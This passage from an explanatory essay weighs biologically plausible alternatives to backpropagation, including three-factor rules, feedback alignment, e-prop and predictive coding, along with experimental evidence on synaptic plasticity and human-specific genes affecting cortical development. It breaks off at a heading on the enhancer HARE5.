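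Timing is a further difficulty. Backpropagation first computes the output, then sends errors back while every unit's earlier activity is stored. Real neurons keep receiving new input, and feedback changes their activity. Bellec, Scherr and colleagues (2020) explain in *A solution to the learning dilemma for recurrent networks of spiking neurons* that the problem is worse in networks with loops. Engineers train those networks with backpropagation through time, which makes a copy of the network for each time step and sends the errors backwards through all the copies. A brain that did this would have to store the state of every neuron and later replay the computation in reverse.

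### Three-factor rules

A three-factor rule needs none of this machinery. It depends on activity before the synapse, activity after it, and a third signal such as dopamine:

Δw = η × M × z

Here M is the third signal and z is the eligibility trace, a decaying memory of recent joint activity at the synapse. At every time step, the old trace shrinks by a factor λ between 0 and 1, and any new joint activity adds to it:

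z(t + 1) = λ z(t) + pre(t) × post(t)

According to Bellec and colleagues, calcium ions and activated enzymes could hold such a trace. The models differ in what they use for "post". For example, *Astrocyte-gated multi-timescale plasticity for online continual learning in deep spiking neural networks* uses a measure of how close the receiving neuron is to firing.

In the small network, both hidden neurons receive an input of 1 and have an activity of 0.5, so both traces start at 0.5. If λ is 0.9 and the third signal arrives three steps later, each trace has decayed to 0.5 × 0.9³, or about 0.36. If the third signal is the error, 0.5, both input weights rise by 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.018, although w_2 should have fallen. The output still improves slightly, because the first neuron has the stronger output weight. If the output weights had been 1 and −2, the same update would have made the output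 worse.

A single broadcast signal can find the right direction if the neurons vary their activity at random. Suppose each hidden neuron is by chance 0.1 more or less active than usual, and its trace records the input times this deviation. The third signal is now the reduction in error compared with a usual trial, and it arrives at once. The four combinations are equally likely:

| Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reduction in error (M) | M × trace for w_1 | M × trace for w_2 |
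|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| −0.1 | +0.1 | −0.3 | 0.03 | −0.03 |
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average | | 0 | 0.02 | −0.01 |

The averages have the same 2 to −1 ratio as the updates from backpropagation. But in half of the trials w_2 moves the wrong way, because the first neuron's fluctuation has more influence on the result.

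This noise gets worse as the network grows. For a neuron with random deviation ξ_j and an input of 1, the update is proportional to

M ξ_j = v_j ξ_j² + Σ v_k ξ_k ξ_j

where the sum runs over all the other hidden neurons. The first term is the neuron's own contribution. The sum averages to zero over many trials, but on any one trial it can be large. If all output weights are equally strong, its typical size is √(N − 1) times that of the first term in a network of N hidden neurons. With 10,001 neurons the noise is a hundred times stronger than the signal, and it takes about 10,000 trials to average it down to the signal's size. Lillicrap and colleagues saw the same weakness when they trained a small network with a reward that was identical for every neuron. It learned slowly, while backpropagation quickly brought the loss close to zero.

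Backpropagation can be written as a three-factor rule. In the update η e v_j x, the product e v_j is a third signal with a separate value for each neuron. So the disagreement is less about the form of the rule than about how much the brain's third signal varies between neurons, and where the separate values come from. Dopamine seems to fall between a single shared signal and a separate value for each neuron, since Bellec and colleagues cite recordings in which dopamine signals differ between target populations.

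### Giving each neuron its own teaching signal

The simplest way around weight transport is to send the errors back through random synapses. Lillicrap and colleagues replaced v_j with a fixed random number b_j:

Δw_j = η e b_j x

They call this feedback alignment because the forward weights come to align with the feedback weights, which never change. Suppose b_2 is 1 and v_2 is −1. At first w_2 rises when it should fall. But as w_2 grows, so does the activity h_2, and the ordinary update for the output weight, η e h_2, pushes v_2 upward. Over many examples v_2 can become positive, and from then on the random feedback has the right sign. A teaching signal less than 90° from backpropagation's pushes the network in roughly the right direction. In their experiments, the angle between the random teaching signal and backpropagation's started near 90° and shrank, though never to zero.

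A synapse in this scheme needs only its input, its neuron's activity and one teaching signal per neuron. The scheme also requires a return pathway from the output to the hidden neurons and some way to keep the teaching signal from disturbing the forward computation. The pathway can be imprecise, since with half of the forward and feedback connections deleted at random, the network still recognised handwritten digits as well as one trained with backpropagation.

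E-prop, the method of Bellec and colleagues, deals with time as well. They proved that the gradient of the loss for a synapse in a network with loops is a sum over time steps:

∂L/∂w_ji = Σ_t (learning signal for neuron j at time t) × (eligibility trace of the synapse at time t)

The trace is exact, and the synapse can update it as the network runs. E-prop approximates the learning signal. The signal's true value depends on how a spike will affect other neurons later, so e-prop counts only the spike's direct effect on the current output error. Each neuron therefore needs to receive the output errors through its own set of weights. These weights can copy the forward weights, stay random, or adapt through a local rule.

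The team tested e-prop on a task from earlier rodent experiments. A simulated animal passes several visual cues on its left and right, then has to turn toward the side that had more of them. The learning signal was zero until the last 150 milliseconds of each 2,250-millisecond trial, long after the cues had gone. The network still learned the task, though a little more slowly than with backpropagation through time. It could learn because some of its neurons had firing thresholds that changed slowly, which made their traces last longer. A network without such neurons failed even with backpropagation through time, so in this case the cell type mattered more than the learning rule.

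Other proposals keep forward activity and teaching signals apart within a single cell. Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory cells of the cortex, have dendrites, or receiving branches, both near the cell body and far from it. In dendritic-error models, forward input arrives near the cell body and feedback arrives at the distant branches, whose state determines how nearby synapses change. *Towards deep learning with segregated dendrites* tests such a rule by computing the update that backpropagation would have made and measuring the angle between that update and the rule's own. In a network with very many weights, two unrelated updates lie at almost exactly 90°, so even a moderately smaller angle means real agreement. The rule is local to the cell, but feedback fibres must reach the correct part of it. *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits* adds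 separate error neurons, and its model learns continuously, without a storage phase.

Burst coding uses the pattern of a neuron's spikes to signal error. A pyramidal neuron can fire single spikes or rapid bursts, and input to its distant dendrites makes bursts more likely. In these models, a synapse strengthens if its neuron bursts more often than usual and weakens if it bursts less often, so the error can be positive or negative. The change depends only on the synapse's own input and the neuron's recent firing. The wiring is more demanding, because some synapses have to pass on the forward message whether or not it comes in bursts, while others have to respond mainly to the bursts.

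### Letting activity settle before the weights change

In predictive coding, every layer predicts the activity of the next one, and the network tries to reduce the mismatches. Their total is an "energy":

E = ½ Σ_k ‖h_k − f_k(h_{k−1})‖²

Here h_k is the activity of layer k and f_k(h_{k−1}) is the prediction from the layer below. Training on one example goes as follows, with the numbers from the small network:

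1. The input stays at 1, and the output is set to its target, also 1.
2. The hidden neurons change their activity until the energy stops falling. The first goes from 0.5 to 0.67 and the second from 0.5 to 0.42.
3. Some mismatch remains: 0.17 at the first hidden neuron, −0.08 at the second and 0.08 at the output.
4. Each weight changes by η times the mismatch at its receiving end times the activity at its sending end. So w_1 rises by 0.017 and w_2 falls by 0.008.

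The input weights change in the same 2 to −1 ratio as before, and each change uses only quantities at the two ends of the synapse. But predictive coding still has the weight transport problem, because in step 2 the output mismatch must shift each hidden neuron's activity in proportion to v_j, which requires feedback connections with the same strengths as the forward ones. It usually also needs an error neuron for each ordinary neuron.

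*Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* (Song, Millidge and colleagues, 2024) argues that the shift in neural activity before the weights change is an advantage in itself. Earlier researchers had treated this shift as an unwanted side effect and kept it tiny so that the weight updates would match backpropagation. Song and colleagues let the activity settle fully and call the result prospective configuration, because the neurons move toward the activity they should have after learning.

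They illustrate this with a bear that sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. If one hidden neuron serves both predictions, all the weights start at 1, and the learning rate is 0.1, one update with backpropagation lowers the prediction of water from 1 to 0.81, but also lowers the correct prediction of salmon from 1 to 0.90. With prospective configuration, the hidden neuron's activity first drops to 0.67. This would make the prediction of salmon too low, so the update increases the weight to that output. Afterward, the prediction of water is 0.92 and the prediction of salmon is 0.99. For the same amount of correction to the water prediction, prospective configuration does less than a third as much damage to the salmon prediction.

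In the team's simulations, prospective configuration learned faster than backpropagation when weights changed after every example, and forgot less when two tasks alternated. It also reproduced a finding from brain scans of people choosing between two options, one of which was more likely to be rewarded. When one option went unrewarded, people's estimate of the other rose. But the simulated network had a hidden neuron that could represent which option was better, so the architecture explains part of this result. The machine-learning tests were also small, and engineers normally average over many examples before changing the weights, which removes much of the disadvantage backpropagation had here.

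### Scores on images and language

Feedback alignment had an error rate of 2.1% on handwritten digits, compared with 2.4% for backpropagation. In 2018, Sergey Bartunov and colleagues tested feedback alignment and a related method on the harder task of classifying images from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. Both methods did much worse than backpropagation. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) surveys later research.

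Fixed random feedback still works poorly in deep networks. Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, tested a version that sends the output error straight to every layer. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, moving from a small network to a 32-layer one raised the accuracy of backpropagation from 51% to 68% but lowered that of random feedback from 36% to 15%. The team then gave each layer its own small network, which learned to predict the final output and shaped the feedback accordingly. This raised the 32-layer score to 50% but required a good deal of extra machinery.

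Feedback weights that learn to match the forward weights do much better. A 2019 method called weight mirror came within half a percentage point of backpropagation's accuracy on ImageNet. So an approximate match that develops during learning seems to be enough, and weight transport no longer looks like a decisive objection.

Predictive coding has caught up only recently. Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025), in *μPC*, trained networks of up to 128 layers, but only on simple tasks. Kerjan, Høier and Scellier (2026), in *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation*, trained a 10-layer network on full-size ImageNet and came within 1.5 percentage points of backpropagation. Their best version compares two settled states, one with the output pulled slightly toward the target and one with it pushed slightly away. It is hard to imagine a brain doing this, but a version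 that needs only one of these states was less than a percentage point worse.

| Rule | Test | Accuracy | Backpropagation | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback alignment | Handwritten digits | 97.9% | 97.6% | Lillicrap and colleagues |
| Direct random feedback | CIFAR-100, 32 layers | 15.2% | 68.0% | Lin and colleagues |
| Feedback through small trained networks | CIFAR-100, 32 layers | 50.5% | 68.0% | Lin and colleagues |
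| Weight mirror | ImageNet, 50 layers | 76.6% | 77.1% | Al Mubasher and Awad |
| Predictive coding | ImageNet, 10 layers | 66.2% | 67.7% | Kerjan and colleagues |
| Forward-Forward | ImageNet | 26.2% | 76.2% (a standard 50-layer network) | Al Mubasher and Awad |

Forward-Forward, in the last row, sends no error backwards. Each layer learns from its own local measure of success. Al Mubasher and Awad found no strictly local rule that equals backpropagation on full ImageNet or on a language model like GPT. Results on smaller tests are better. *Learning in Deep Networks under Dale's Constraint* (2026) reports 42% accuracy on a 200-category version of ImageNet with a local Hebbian rule, though with matching forward and feedback weights. *Biologically Plausible Learning via Bidirectional Spike-Based Distillation* (2025) claims results comparable to backpropagation for a network of spiking neurons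 on five datasets of small images.

There is much less evidence on language. E-prop came close to backpropagation through time at recognising speech sounds in recordings of 630 speakers. For written text, Salvatori and Forasassi (2026), in *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, connected a shallow predictive-coding network in a loop, because error signals fade as they travel back through many layers. Activity can go round the loop as often as needed, while errors travel only a short way. A looped network with 8.7 million weights, trained on Wikipedia text, reached a perplexity of 110.8, meaning it was about as uncertain of the next piece of text as if choosing among 111 equally likely options. The same network reached 112.6 with gradients computed by standard mathematics.

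That comparison shows that the learning rule did not reduce this network's performance. It doesn't show that the network would match an ordinary transformer. With 8.7 million weights, the network is also tiny compared with current language models. Salvatori and Forasassi had to replace the natural settling of activity with a numerical shortcut of up to 400 steps for each update, so the experiment is weak evidence about what neurons could do.

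The large-scale successes also favour the view of Song and colleagues' predecessors that local signals can imitate backpropagation. Kerjan and colleagues pulled the output very slightly toward its target, which makes the updates approximate backpropagation. On a reduced version of ImageNet, this worked better than setting the output partway to its target. No one has yet shown the advantages of prospective configuration, in which the network settles fully, at that scale.

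Benchmark scores can't establish which learning rule the brain uses. A rule might fail on ImageNet but work well in a brain with better innate wiring and richer training signals, or it might succeed on ImageNet but need connections that no brain has. The scores do show that the biological obstacles don't rule out something close to backpropagation.

### What the genome would have to specify

All of these formulas are short. A three-factor rule has two constants, the learning rate and the decay of the trace, which fit into four bytes. Encoding the molecules that carry out the rule takes more space, but even ten dedicated proteins of average length would take less than 4 kilobytes, about a thousandth of the 3.2 megabytes estimated earlier.

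It is harder to estimate how much genetic information the feedback pathways need. Random feedback needs little, since an instruction such as "connect back to the previous area" is enough. The genome can't store feedback weights that match the forward ones, for the same reason it can't store the forward ones, but a learning rule can produce them. Song and colleagues note that in predictive coding the forward and feedback synapses between two neurons change by the same amount. If both also decay by 1% at each update, any initial difference between them halves in about 69 updates. The decay adds one more constant to the learning rule, but this method works only where each forward connection has a feedback connection between the same two neurons.

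Error neurons raise a similar problem, because molecular labels can guide a fibre to the right type of cell but can't pair each neuron with its own error neuron. Position or early activity would have to do that. Dendritic errors and burst coding need feedback that ends on the right part of the cell, through synapses with the right properties. All of this is architecture by the test of which code an engineer would have to edit. The brain could run something close to backpropagation with a few lines in `update`, but most of the code needed to make that possible would be in `build`.

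## Measurements of synaptic change in living brains

Backpropagation and three-factor rules require different signals to reach a synapse, and experimenters can look for those signals while an animal learns. But for a long time, most of what they knew about synaptic change came from brain slices kept alive in a dish.

### Spike timing in slices

In a typical slice experiment, electrodes make two connected neurons fire in a fixed order many times, and the experimenter then checks whether the synapse between them has changed. Often it strengthens if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one, and weakens if it fires just after. Neuroscientists call this spike-timing-dependent plasticity and commonly describe it with two curves:

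Δw = A e^(−Δt/τ) if the sending neuron fires first

Δw = −B e^(−Δt/τ) if the receiving neuron fires first

Here Δt is the gap between the two spikes, A and B set the largest possible change, and τ sets how quickly the effect fades as the gap grows. If τ is 20 milliseconds, a gap of 10 milliseconds gives 61% of the full effect, and a gap of one second gives about 10^−22 of it. Cone and Shouval (*Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields*, 2021) therefore doubt that such a rule can explain learning from behaviour, where the result of an action may come seconds later.

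Several learning algorithms could produce the same curves. A slice has no task to succeed or fail at, so a third signal such as dopamine may stay roughly constant throughout the experiment, which would make a three-factor rule look like a two-factor rule. *Chronic and Acute Manipulation of Cortical Glutamate Transmission* reports that in slices of striatum, dopamine determined whether a synapse strengthened or weakened. A synapse that changed in proportion to how fast the receiving neuron's activity was rising or falling would also produce similar curves. That rate of change could carry an error signal, which would make the rule similar to backpropagation.

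Slice experiments also repeat the same firing pattern, whereas activity in a living cortex varies from trial to trial. According to *Synaptic Plasticity Is Predicted by Spatiotemporal Firing Rate Patterns*, it is unclear whether the slice results hold under those conditions. Precise timing probably matters in some living circuits. *Wired together, change together* found that firing patterns spanning milliseconds had lasting effects on how well spikes passed from pyramidal neurons to certain inhibitory neurons. It also cites other timing effects in living animals.

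### Dopamine and the striatum

Sho Yagishita and colleagues supplied the third signal themselves in *A critical time window for dopamine actions on the structural plasticity* (2014). They worked on the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum, and watched single dendritic spines, the small knobs on which many synapses sit. A larger spine generally means a stronger synapse. *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* describes the procedure:

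1. Light released glutamate, the main excitatory chemical, at one spine, imitating a signal from another neuron.
2. The receiving neuron fired three spikes immediately afterwards. The team repeated this pairing ten times in about a second.
3. After a chosen delay, light activated the dopamine fibres ten times within 0.3 seconds.
4. The team ran the whole sequence 15 times and measured the spine.

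Dopamine enlarged the spine only if it came between 0.3 and 2 seconds after the start of the one-second pairing, so the window closed about a second after the pairing ended. The window is narrow because an enzyme in the thin dendrites quickly breaks down the messenger molecule through which dopamine acts.

The striatal experiment is good evidence for the eligibility trace that three-factor rules need, and the same review counts experiments in the cortex and hippocampus as further evidence. But the striatal result is consistent with both sides of the dispute, because backpropagation also has the form of a three-factor rule if each neuron gets its own third signal. The experimenters controlled when the dopamine arrived and looked at individual spines, so they couldn't learn whether neighbouring neurons in a behaving animal would receive different signals.

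### Place fields from a single event

Many neurons in the hippocampus, a structure important for memory and navigation, fire only when an animal is in a particular location, called the neuron's place field. In 2017, Katie Bittner and colleagues reported that a single plateau potential, a long surge of voltage in a neuron's dendrites, could create a place field. The plateau strengthened inputs that had been active within several seconds of it, even though many of these inputs had not coincided with any spike or measurable excitation at the cell body.

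Milstein, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Bidirectional synaptic plasticity rapidly modifies hippocampal representations*, tested whether plateaus could also move an existing place field. Mice ran for water on a circular treadmill about 185 centimetres long. On each of a few laps, when the mouse reached a chosen spot, the team injected current into one neuron for 0.3 seconds to trigger a plateau. They ran this procedure 26 times in 24 neurons that already had place fields. In most cases the field moved to the new spot, and its peak ended up an average of 19.5 centimetres from where the plateau had occurred. On average, the neuron's voltage rose by up to 6.7 millivolts near the new spot and fell by up to 3.9 millivolts near the old one.

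The team artificially raised the voltage of silent neurons and lowered that of neurons with place fields, but neither change affected the direction of plasticity. This is evidence against a Hebbian explanation in which the neuron's own activity determines which inputs weaken. In the team's model, the direction depends instead on the synapse's current strength, so a plateau strengthens weak inputs and weakens strong ones.

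Strengthening extended about 2.2 times as far before the plateau as after it. The neuron therefore starts firing before the animal reaches the spot where the plateau occurred, and a faster run makes a wider field. At 20 centimetres a second, for instance, two seconds of eligible inputs cover 40 centimetres of track.

Place fields also seem to form this way without an electrode. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, silent neurons acquired place fields within a single lap. The field appeared after about 23 laps on average, and the neuron had been active at that location on only about one of those laps. This pattern is quite different from what gradual strengthening over many laps would produce.

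*Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales* treats the hippocampal results as support for three-factor rules, with the plateau as the third factor. Milstein and colleagues think the rule may be fundamentally different, because the receiving neuron doesn't have to be active when the input arrives. In the notation used earlier, the trace would depend on `pre` alone instead of `pre × post`.

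A plateau potential in one neuron drives synaptic change in that neuron and not in its neighbours. This counts against the idea that every synapse learns from one shared signal. It is much weaker evidence for backpropagation, because nobody has shown that plateaus represent errors. *A simple model for Behavioral Time Scale Synaptic Plasticity (BTSP)* treats their timing as approximately random. If so, plateaus may assign neurons to new memories more or less at random. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* instead lists circumstances that favour plateaus, such as exploring a new environment, which could make them a more selective signal.

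### Two rules in one neuron

A pyramidal neuron has basal dendrites near its cell body and more distant apical dendrites that reach toward the surface of the brain. Wright, Hedrick and Komiyama (2025) found that synapses on the two kinds of dendrite follow different plasticity rules (*Distinct synaptic plasticity rules operate across dendritic compartments in vivo during learning*).

The mice learned over two weeks to press a lever for water when they heard a tone. Meanwhile, the team tracked individual synapses in the motor cortex with two fluorescent sensors. One sensor detected glutamate arriving at a synapse, and the other detected calcium in the receiving neuron (Dolan, 2025, *Different parts of the same neuron learn in different ways, study finds*). The team could therefore compare each synapse's input with the neuron's output.

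Basal synapses tended to strengthen if they were active when the neuron fired, as a Hebbian rule predicts. Apical synapses tended to strengthen if they were active together with their neighbours, whether or not the neuron fired. Stopping some neurons from firing reduced strengthening in the basal dendrites, but strengthening continued in the apical ones. This test provides causal evidence, at least for the role of the neuron's firing.

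Neither rule as measured includes a reward or error signal. A shared dopamine signal might determine which basal synapses stay stronger, or feedback to the apical dendrites might guide changes in the neuron, but the sensors tracked neither signal. The experiment makes a single Hebbian rule for the whole neuron unlikely but doesn't favour either of the two larger theories.

Other studies support separate learning in the two sets of dendrites but don't establish what drives it. Godenzini, Shai and Palmer (2022), in *Dendritic Compartmentalization of Learning-Related Plasticity*, taught mice to fear a sound. Afterwards the sound produced larger calcium responses in the outermost apical branches, called the tuft, but not in the basal dendrites. In *Learning enhances behaviorally relevant representations in apical dendrites*, mice learned to distinguish two directions of whisker movement, only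 one of which brought a reward. Tuft selectivity increased equally for both directions. Exposure to the movements alone didn't have this effect, so reward mattered, but it didn't simply strengthen responses to whatever preceded it. A shared signal that permits learning could explain this, and so could individual errors, since a mouse has to recognise both directions to tell them apart.

### Climbing fibres in the cerebellum

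The cerebellum contains the best-known candidate for a specific teaching signal. Each Purkinje cell there receives input from a great many parallel fibres, which come from granule cells, but normally from only one climbing fibre, which comes from the brainstem. A puff of air to the eye activates climbing fibres, and if a tone regularly precedes the puff, the animal learns to blink at the tone. On the standard account, parallel-fibre synapses weaken if they are active at about the time the climbing fibre fires.

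In the small network used earlier to explain backpropagation, the synapses onto the output neuron changed by η e h_j, the learning rate times the error times the input. A climbing fibre could supply e, and a parallel fibre h_j, with the sign reversed because Purkinje cells are inhibitory. Different Purkinje cells can receive different errors, so this is more precise than one signal for the whole brain. But it leaves out the hard half of backpropagation, which is working out an error for neurons further from the output. The climbing fibre brings its Purkinje cell an error, so the error doesn't have to be passed back through the cell's output synapses.

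The rule is disputed even here. *Climbing Fibers Provide Graded Error Signals in Cerebellar Learning* describes a proposal by Bouvier and colleagues in which a synapse weakens only if a spontaneous climbing-fibre signal disturbs the movement and a later one signals an error. This resembles the learning from random fluctuations described earlier. According to the review, existing data on eye movements don't support the proposal.

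### A direct search for individual error signals

To recognise a neuron's individual error signal, an experimenter has to know whether the neuron should become more or less active, which nobody knows during ordinary behaviour. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, avoided this problem by choosing what each neuron contributed to the task. Nature published the study in February 2026, but the numbers below come from the preprint.

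The team chose eight or ten pyramidal neurons in a mouse's retrosplenial cortex, an area that helps with navigation, and divided them at random into two equal groups. A computer measured their activity through a microscope and used it to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group, P+, turned the stripes toward a target angle, and activity in the other, P−, turned them away. The mouse had 28 seconds to reach the target and earn a drop of sugar water. At the start, the team set the difficulty so that ordinary activity would succeed about half the time. The six mice trained for two weeks, and their average success rate stayed above 75% in the second week. P+ neurons maintained their activity, while P− neurons became less active.

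This improvement alone doesn't show that neurons received individual errors. A broadcast reward could also have produced it, because so few neurons control the stripes. With ten neurons of equal influence, the noise would be only three times the signal by the formula given earlier, and averaging over about nine trials would reduce it to the signal's size.

The stronger evidence comes from the dendrites. Activity near the cell body and activity in the distant apical trunk usually occur together, so the team fitted a line predicting the dendritic signal from the signal near the cell body. They then recorded the residual, which is the measured dendritic signal minus the predicted one. If the line predicts 8 and the measured signal is 9, the residual is +1.

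The residuals of P+ neurons were relatively high and those of P− neurons relatively low when the stripes moved toward the target, and the pattern reversed when the stripes moved away. All six mice showed this pattern, and it held among neurons whose activity near the cell body was the same in both conditions. A single broadcast error would have pushed both groups of neurons in the same direction. When the team activated inhibitory neurons that suppress the apical dendrites in a second group of mice, the opposite signals disappeared and the mice failed to learn normally.

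Mark Harnett, who led the research, told MIT that this was the first biological evidence of learning from neuron-specific signals in the cortex. Of the experiments so far, it is the clearest evidence against a purely shared third signal. It is less clear that the neuron-specific signals are errors used for learning. Activity in P+ neurons moves the stripes toward the target by design, so extra input to their dendrites could be causing the improvement rather than carrying information about it. The comparison at equal activity near the cell body makes this less likely, though the measurement there only estimates how much the neuron fires.

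Two of the team's other findings add to the doubt. Neurons with no direct control over the stripes showed the same pattern if their activity was correlated with one of the groups. Backpropagation would send them errors only to the extent that they influenced the controlling neurons, and the experiment didn't measure that influence. The residuals also tracked whether the error was rising or falling rather than its size. Ordinary backpropagation would require a change even if the stripes stayed still at the wrong angle.

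The results of suppressing the dendrites are also ambiguous, because suppression made the neurons less active overall and continued throughout the task. It could therefore have disrupted moment-to-moment processing as well as teaching signals. Francioni and colleagues leave this question open, as well as the source of the signals. They also note that the results could fit target propagation, a method that gives each neuron a target for its activity instead of an error. A more demanding test would be to move neurons from P+ to P− halfway through training. If a neuron's dendritic signal then changed sign before its activity adapted, the evidence that each neuron receives its own teaching signal would be much stronger.

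### How many learning rules there are

| Synapses | What accompanies the change | Usual effect |
|---|---|---|
| Striatum | The receiving neuron's spikes, then dopamine | Active inputs strengthen |
| Hippocampus, area CA1 | A plateau potential in the receiving neuron | Weak inputs strengthen, strong ones weaken |
| Motor cortex, basal dendrites | The receiving neuron's spikes | Active inputs strengthen |
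| Motor cortex, apical dendrites | Activity at neighbouring synapses | Active inputs strengthen |
| Cerebellum, parallel fibres | A signal from the climbing fibre | Active inputs weaken |

These differences are too large for one fixed formula, but some could be settings of a more general one. An engineer might write a single `update` that multiplies recent input by another signal, then choose that signal and the direction of change for each region. The plateau rule would also need the synapse's current strength. Researchers don't yet know enough to say how many rules could be combined this way. *Synaptic plasticity through a naturalistic lens* notes that most known rules describe a whole pathway between two groups of neurons, which could hide differences between individual synapses. The number of rules could also be an underestimate because Wright and colleagues studied one type of neuron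 in one region.

The cortex could run roughly the same algorithm everywhere even if it uses several learning rules, because every area could have the same two rules in the same two sets of dendrites. The fear experiment in the auditory cortex changed only the apical tuft, while lever training in the motor cortex strengthened synapses in both sets of dendrites. This difference isn't good evidence that the areas follow different rules, because the experiments used different tasks and measurements.

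The genome could also easily hold several learning rules. Ten rules would take 2 kilobytes, at the 200 bytes each assumed earlier. If each of 5,000 cell types had a separate rule for each of its two compartments, the rules would take 2 megabytes, most of the 3.2 megabytes estimated for the brain's specification, but no measurements so far suggest that much variety.

### Conserved proteins

Mice and humans build their synapses from largely the same proteins, including the receptors that detect glutamate and dopamine and the enzymes that then alter the synapse. Many of these proteins have changed very little since the two lineages separated, likely in part because changes to them do harm. *Synaptic memory and CaMKII* cites studies of mice with a mutation that replaces just one of the several hundred amino acids in CaMKII, an enzyme involved in strengthening synapses. These studies show that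 the enzyme matters for the spatial selectivity of neurons in the hippocampus.

A learning rule can therefore be intricate and essential to human thought without being what separates humans from other mammals. A child in a French-speaking household learns French and the cat doesn't, though they have much the same synaptic machinery. If their learning rule is also much the same, the child's advantage must come from something else, such as a larger cortex, different rewards or a longer period of learning. This weakens the idea that humans inherit a uniquely good learning rule, but it leaves open how much of the genome's few megabytes the shared rule takes up.

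But similar proteins don't guarantee identical rules. A synapse's behaviour also depends on how much of each protein it contains, where the proteins sit and when the cell makes them. A small change in the DNA that regulates a gene could, for example, lengthen an eligibility trace without changing any protein's sequence. These measurements also come almost entirely from rodents. Daniel Tornero, a neuroscientist at the University of Barcelona, said in Science Media Centre Spain's *Synapses in individual neurons do not follow a single strategy during learning* that the processes might be slightly different in people. He mentioned experiments in which mice with transplanted human cells showed enhanced abilities. Such transplants change more than the learning rule, so they can't isolate its effect, but they are a reason not to treat human and mouse synapses as interchangeable.

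## What human-specific genetic changes do in the developing brain

To find out what sets people apart from other mammals, researchers look for DNA that changed after the human line split from the chimpanzee's. They put the human version into cells or animals and compare its effects with those of the older version.

Human-specific genetic changes are direct evidence of what evolution altered recently, but only indirect evidence of what the genome mainly specifies about the brain. Even if most of the few megabytes of genetic information about the brain specified rewards, the genetic differences between people and chimpanzees could mostly affect the size of the cortex.

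### Kinds of change and ways to test them

Some changes added genes. When a cell accidentally copies a stretch of DNA twice, its descendants carry a spare gene, often incomplete, which can acquire a new effect. Other changes altered regulatory DNA, much of which consists of enhancers. An enhancer is a stretch of DNA that raises the activity of a gene, which may be far away. A change can also replace a single amino acid in a protein.

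Nearly all living people share some genetic changes that Neanderthals and Denisovans, their closest extinct relatives, lacked. *What Are the Human-Specific Aspects of Neocortex Development?* reports just under 100 changed amino acids and about 30,000 changed letters outside protein-coding DNA. Recording a letter's position and new value takes about 34 bits, so the whole list would fit into about 130 kilobytes. Most of the changes probably do nothing. The best-known duplicated genes are older and aren't on the list.

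No single test can follow a change all the way from DNA to human thought:

| Test | Method | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Reporter assay | Join a stretch of DNA to a gene whose product glows or stains | Shows that the stretch can raise gene activity, but not which gene it normally controls or whether an animal would differ |
| Organoid | Grow stem cells into a small clump of tissue resembling fetal brain | Has no senses or behaviour, and batches vary |
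| Brief expression in an embryo | Drive a gene into some brain cells with an electric pulse | The gene may be far more active than it is in people |
| Genetically altered mouse | Breed mice that carry the human version | The human version works among mouse genes and mouse cell types |
| Genetically altered monkey | Do the same in a primate | Animals are few, and experiments raise serious ethical problems |
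| Transplant | Let human neurons grow in a mouse's cortex | A few human cells have to work in a foreign brain |

### Changes that add neurons

Cortical neurons come from progenitors, dividing cells in the fetal brain. After each division, a daughter cell can stay a progenitor or become a neuron, and a small change in the proportion that stay progenitors compounds over successive rounds. As an illustration, suppose that 90% of daughter cells stay progenitors through ten rounds of division. Raising that figure to 91% leaves 12% more progenitors at the end, and adding an eleventh round at 90% leaves 80% more.

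The duplicated gene ARHGAP11B increases the number of progenitors. The review *Human-Specific Genes, Cortical Progenitor Cells, and Microcephaly* reports that in mouse embryos that received the gene by electric pulse, progenitors multiplied, and in half of the cases the normally smooth cortex folded. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B induces hallmarks of neocortical expansion in developing ferret neocortex* (Kalebic, Gilardi and colleagues, 2018) reports that ferrets with the gene also produced neurons for longer. The extra neurons belonged to the upper layers of the cortex, whose cells mostly connect cortical areas with each other.

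Both experiments may have produced unnaturally large amounts of the protein. Heide and his co-workers (2020) therefore gave marmosets, small monkeys, the gene together with its own human promoter, the stretch of DNA where a gene starts being read. This kept the gene's activity close to its natural level. They examined fetuses at 101 days, about 50 days before marmosets are normally born. MPI-CBG's *Evolutionary key for a bigger brain*, a statement from Heide's institute, describes a larger and thicker cortex with folds, which marmosets don't normally have at that age.

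The marmosets were never born, so the experiment can't show whether they would have learned better, but there is some evidence from mice. *Human-specific ARHGAP11B ensures human-like basal progenitor levels in hominid cerebral organoids* cites a line of mice with normal levels of the protein. These mice kept a larger cortex into adulthood and had better cognitive abilities. An engineer would reproduce these effects by raising a number in `cell_counts`, so ARHGAP11B supports the architecture answer.

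NOTCH2NL is a family of three similar genes, each a partial copy of NOTCH2. They strengthen Notch signalling, which keeps progenitors from turning into neurons. *Evolving Roles of Notch Signaling in Cortical Development* reports that extra NOTCH2NL delayed the production of neurons in mouse embryos and human organoids. Removing it made neurons form earlier and reduced their total number. People who lack some of these genes can have unusually small heads, and people with extra copies can have large ones, though the deletions and duplications involved also affect neighbouring genes. *Evolution of Human Brain Size-Associated NOTCH2NL Genes Proceeds toward Reduced Protein Levels* finds that the genes have been evolving to produce less protein, which suggests that more isn't always better.

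NOTCH2NL is better evidence that the genome specifies the brain's architecture than that it specifies developmental timing. The gene delays the differentiation of neural progenitors, but this delay comes before most learning, and its lasting result is more cells. It would count as evidence for timing if it also changed the order in which brain areas mature or how long they stay plastic.

### The enhancer HARE5

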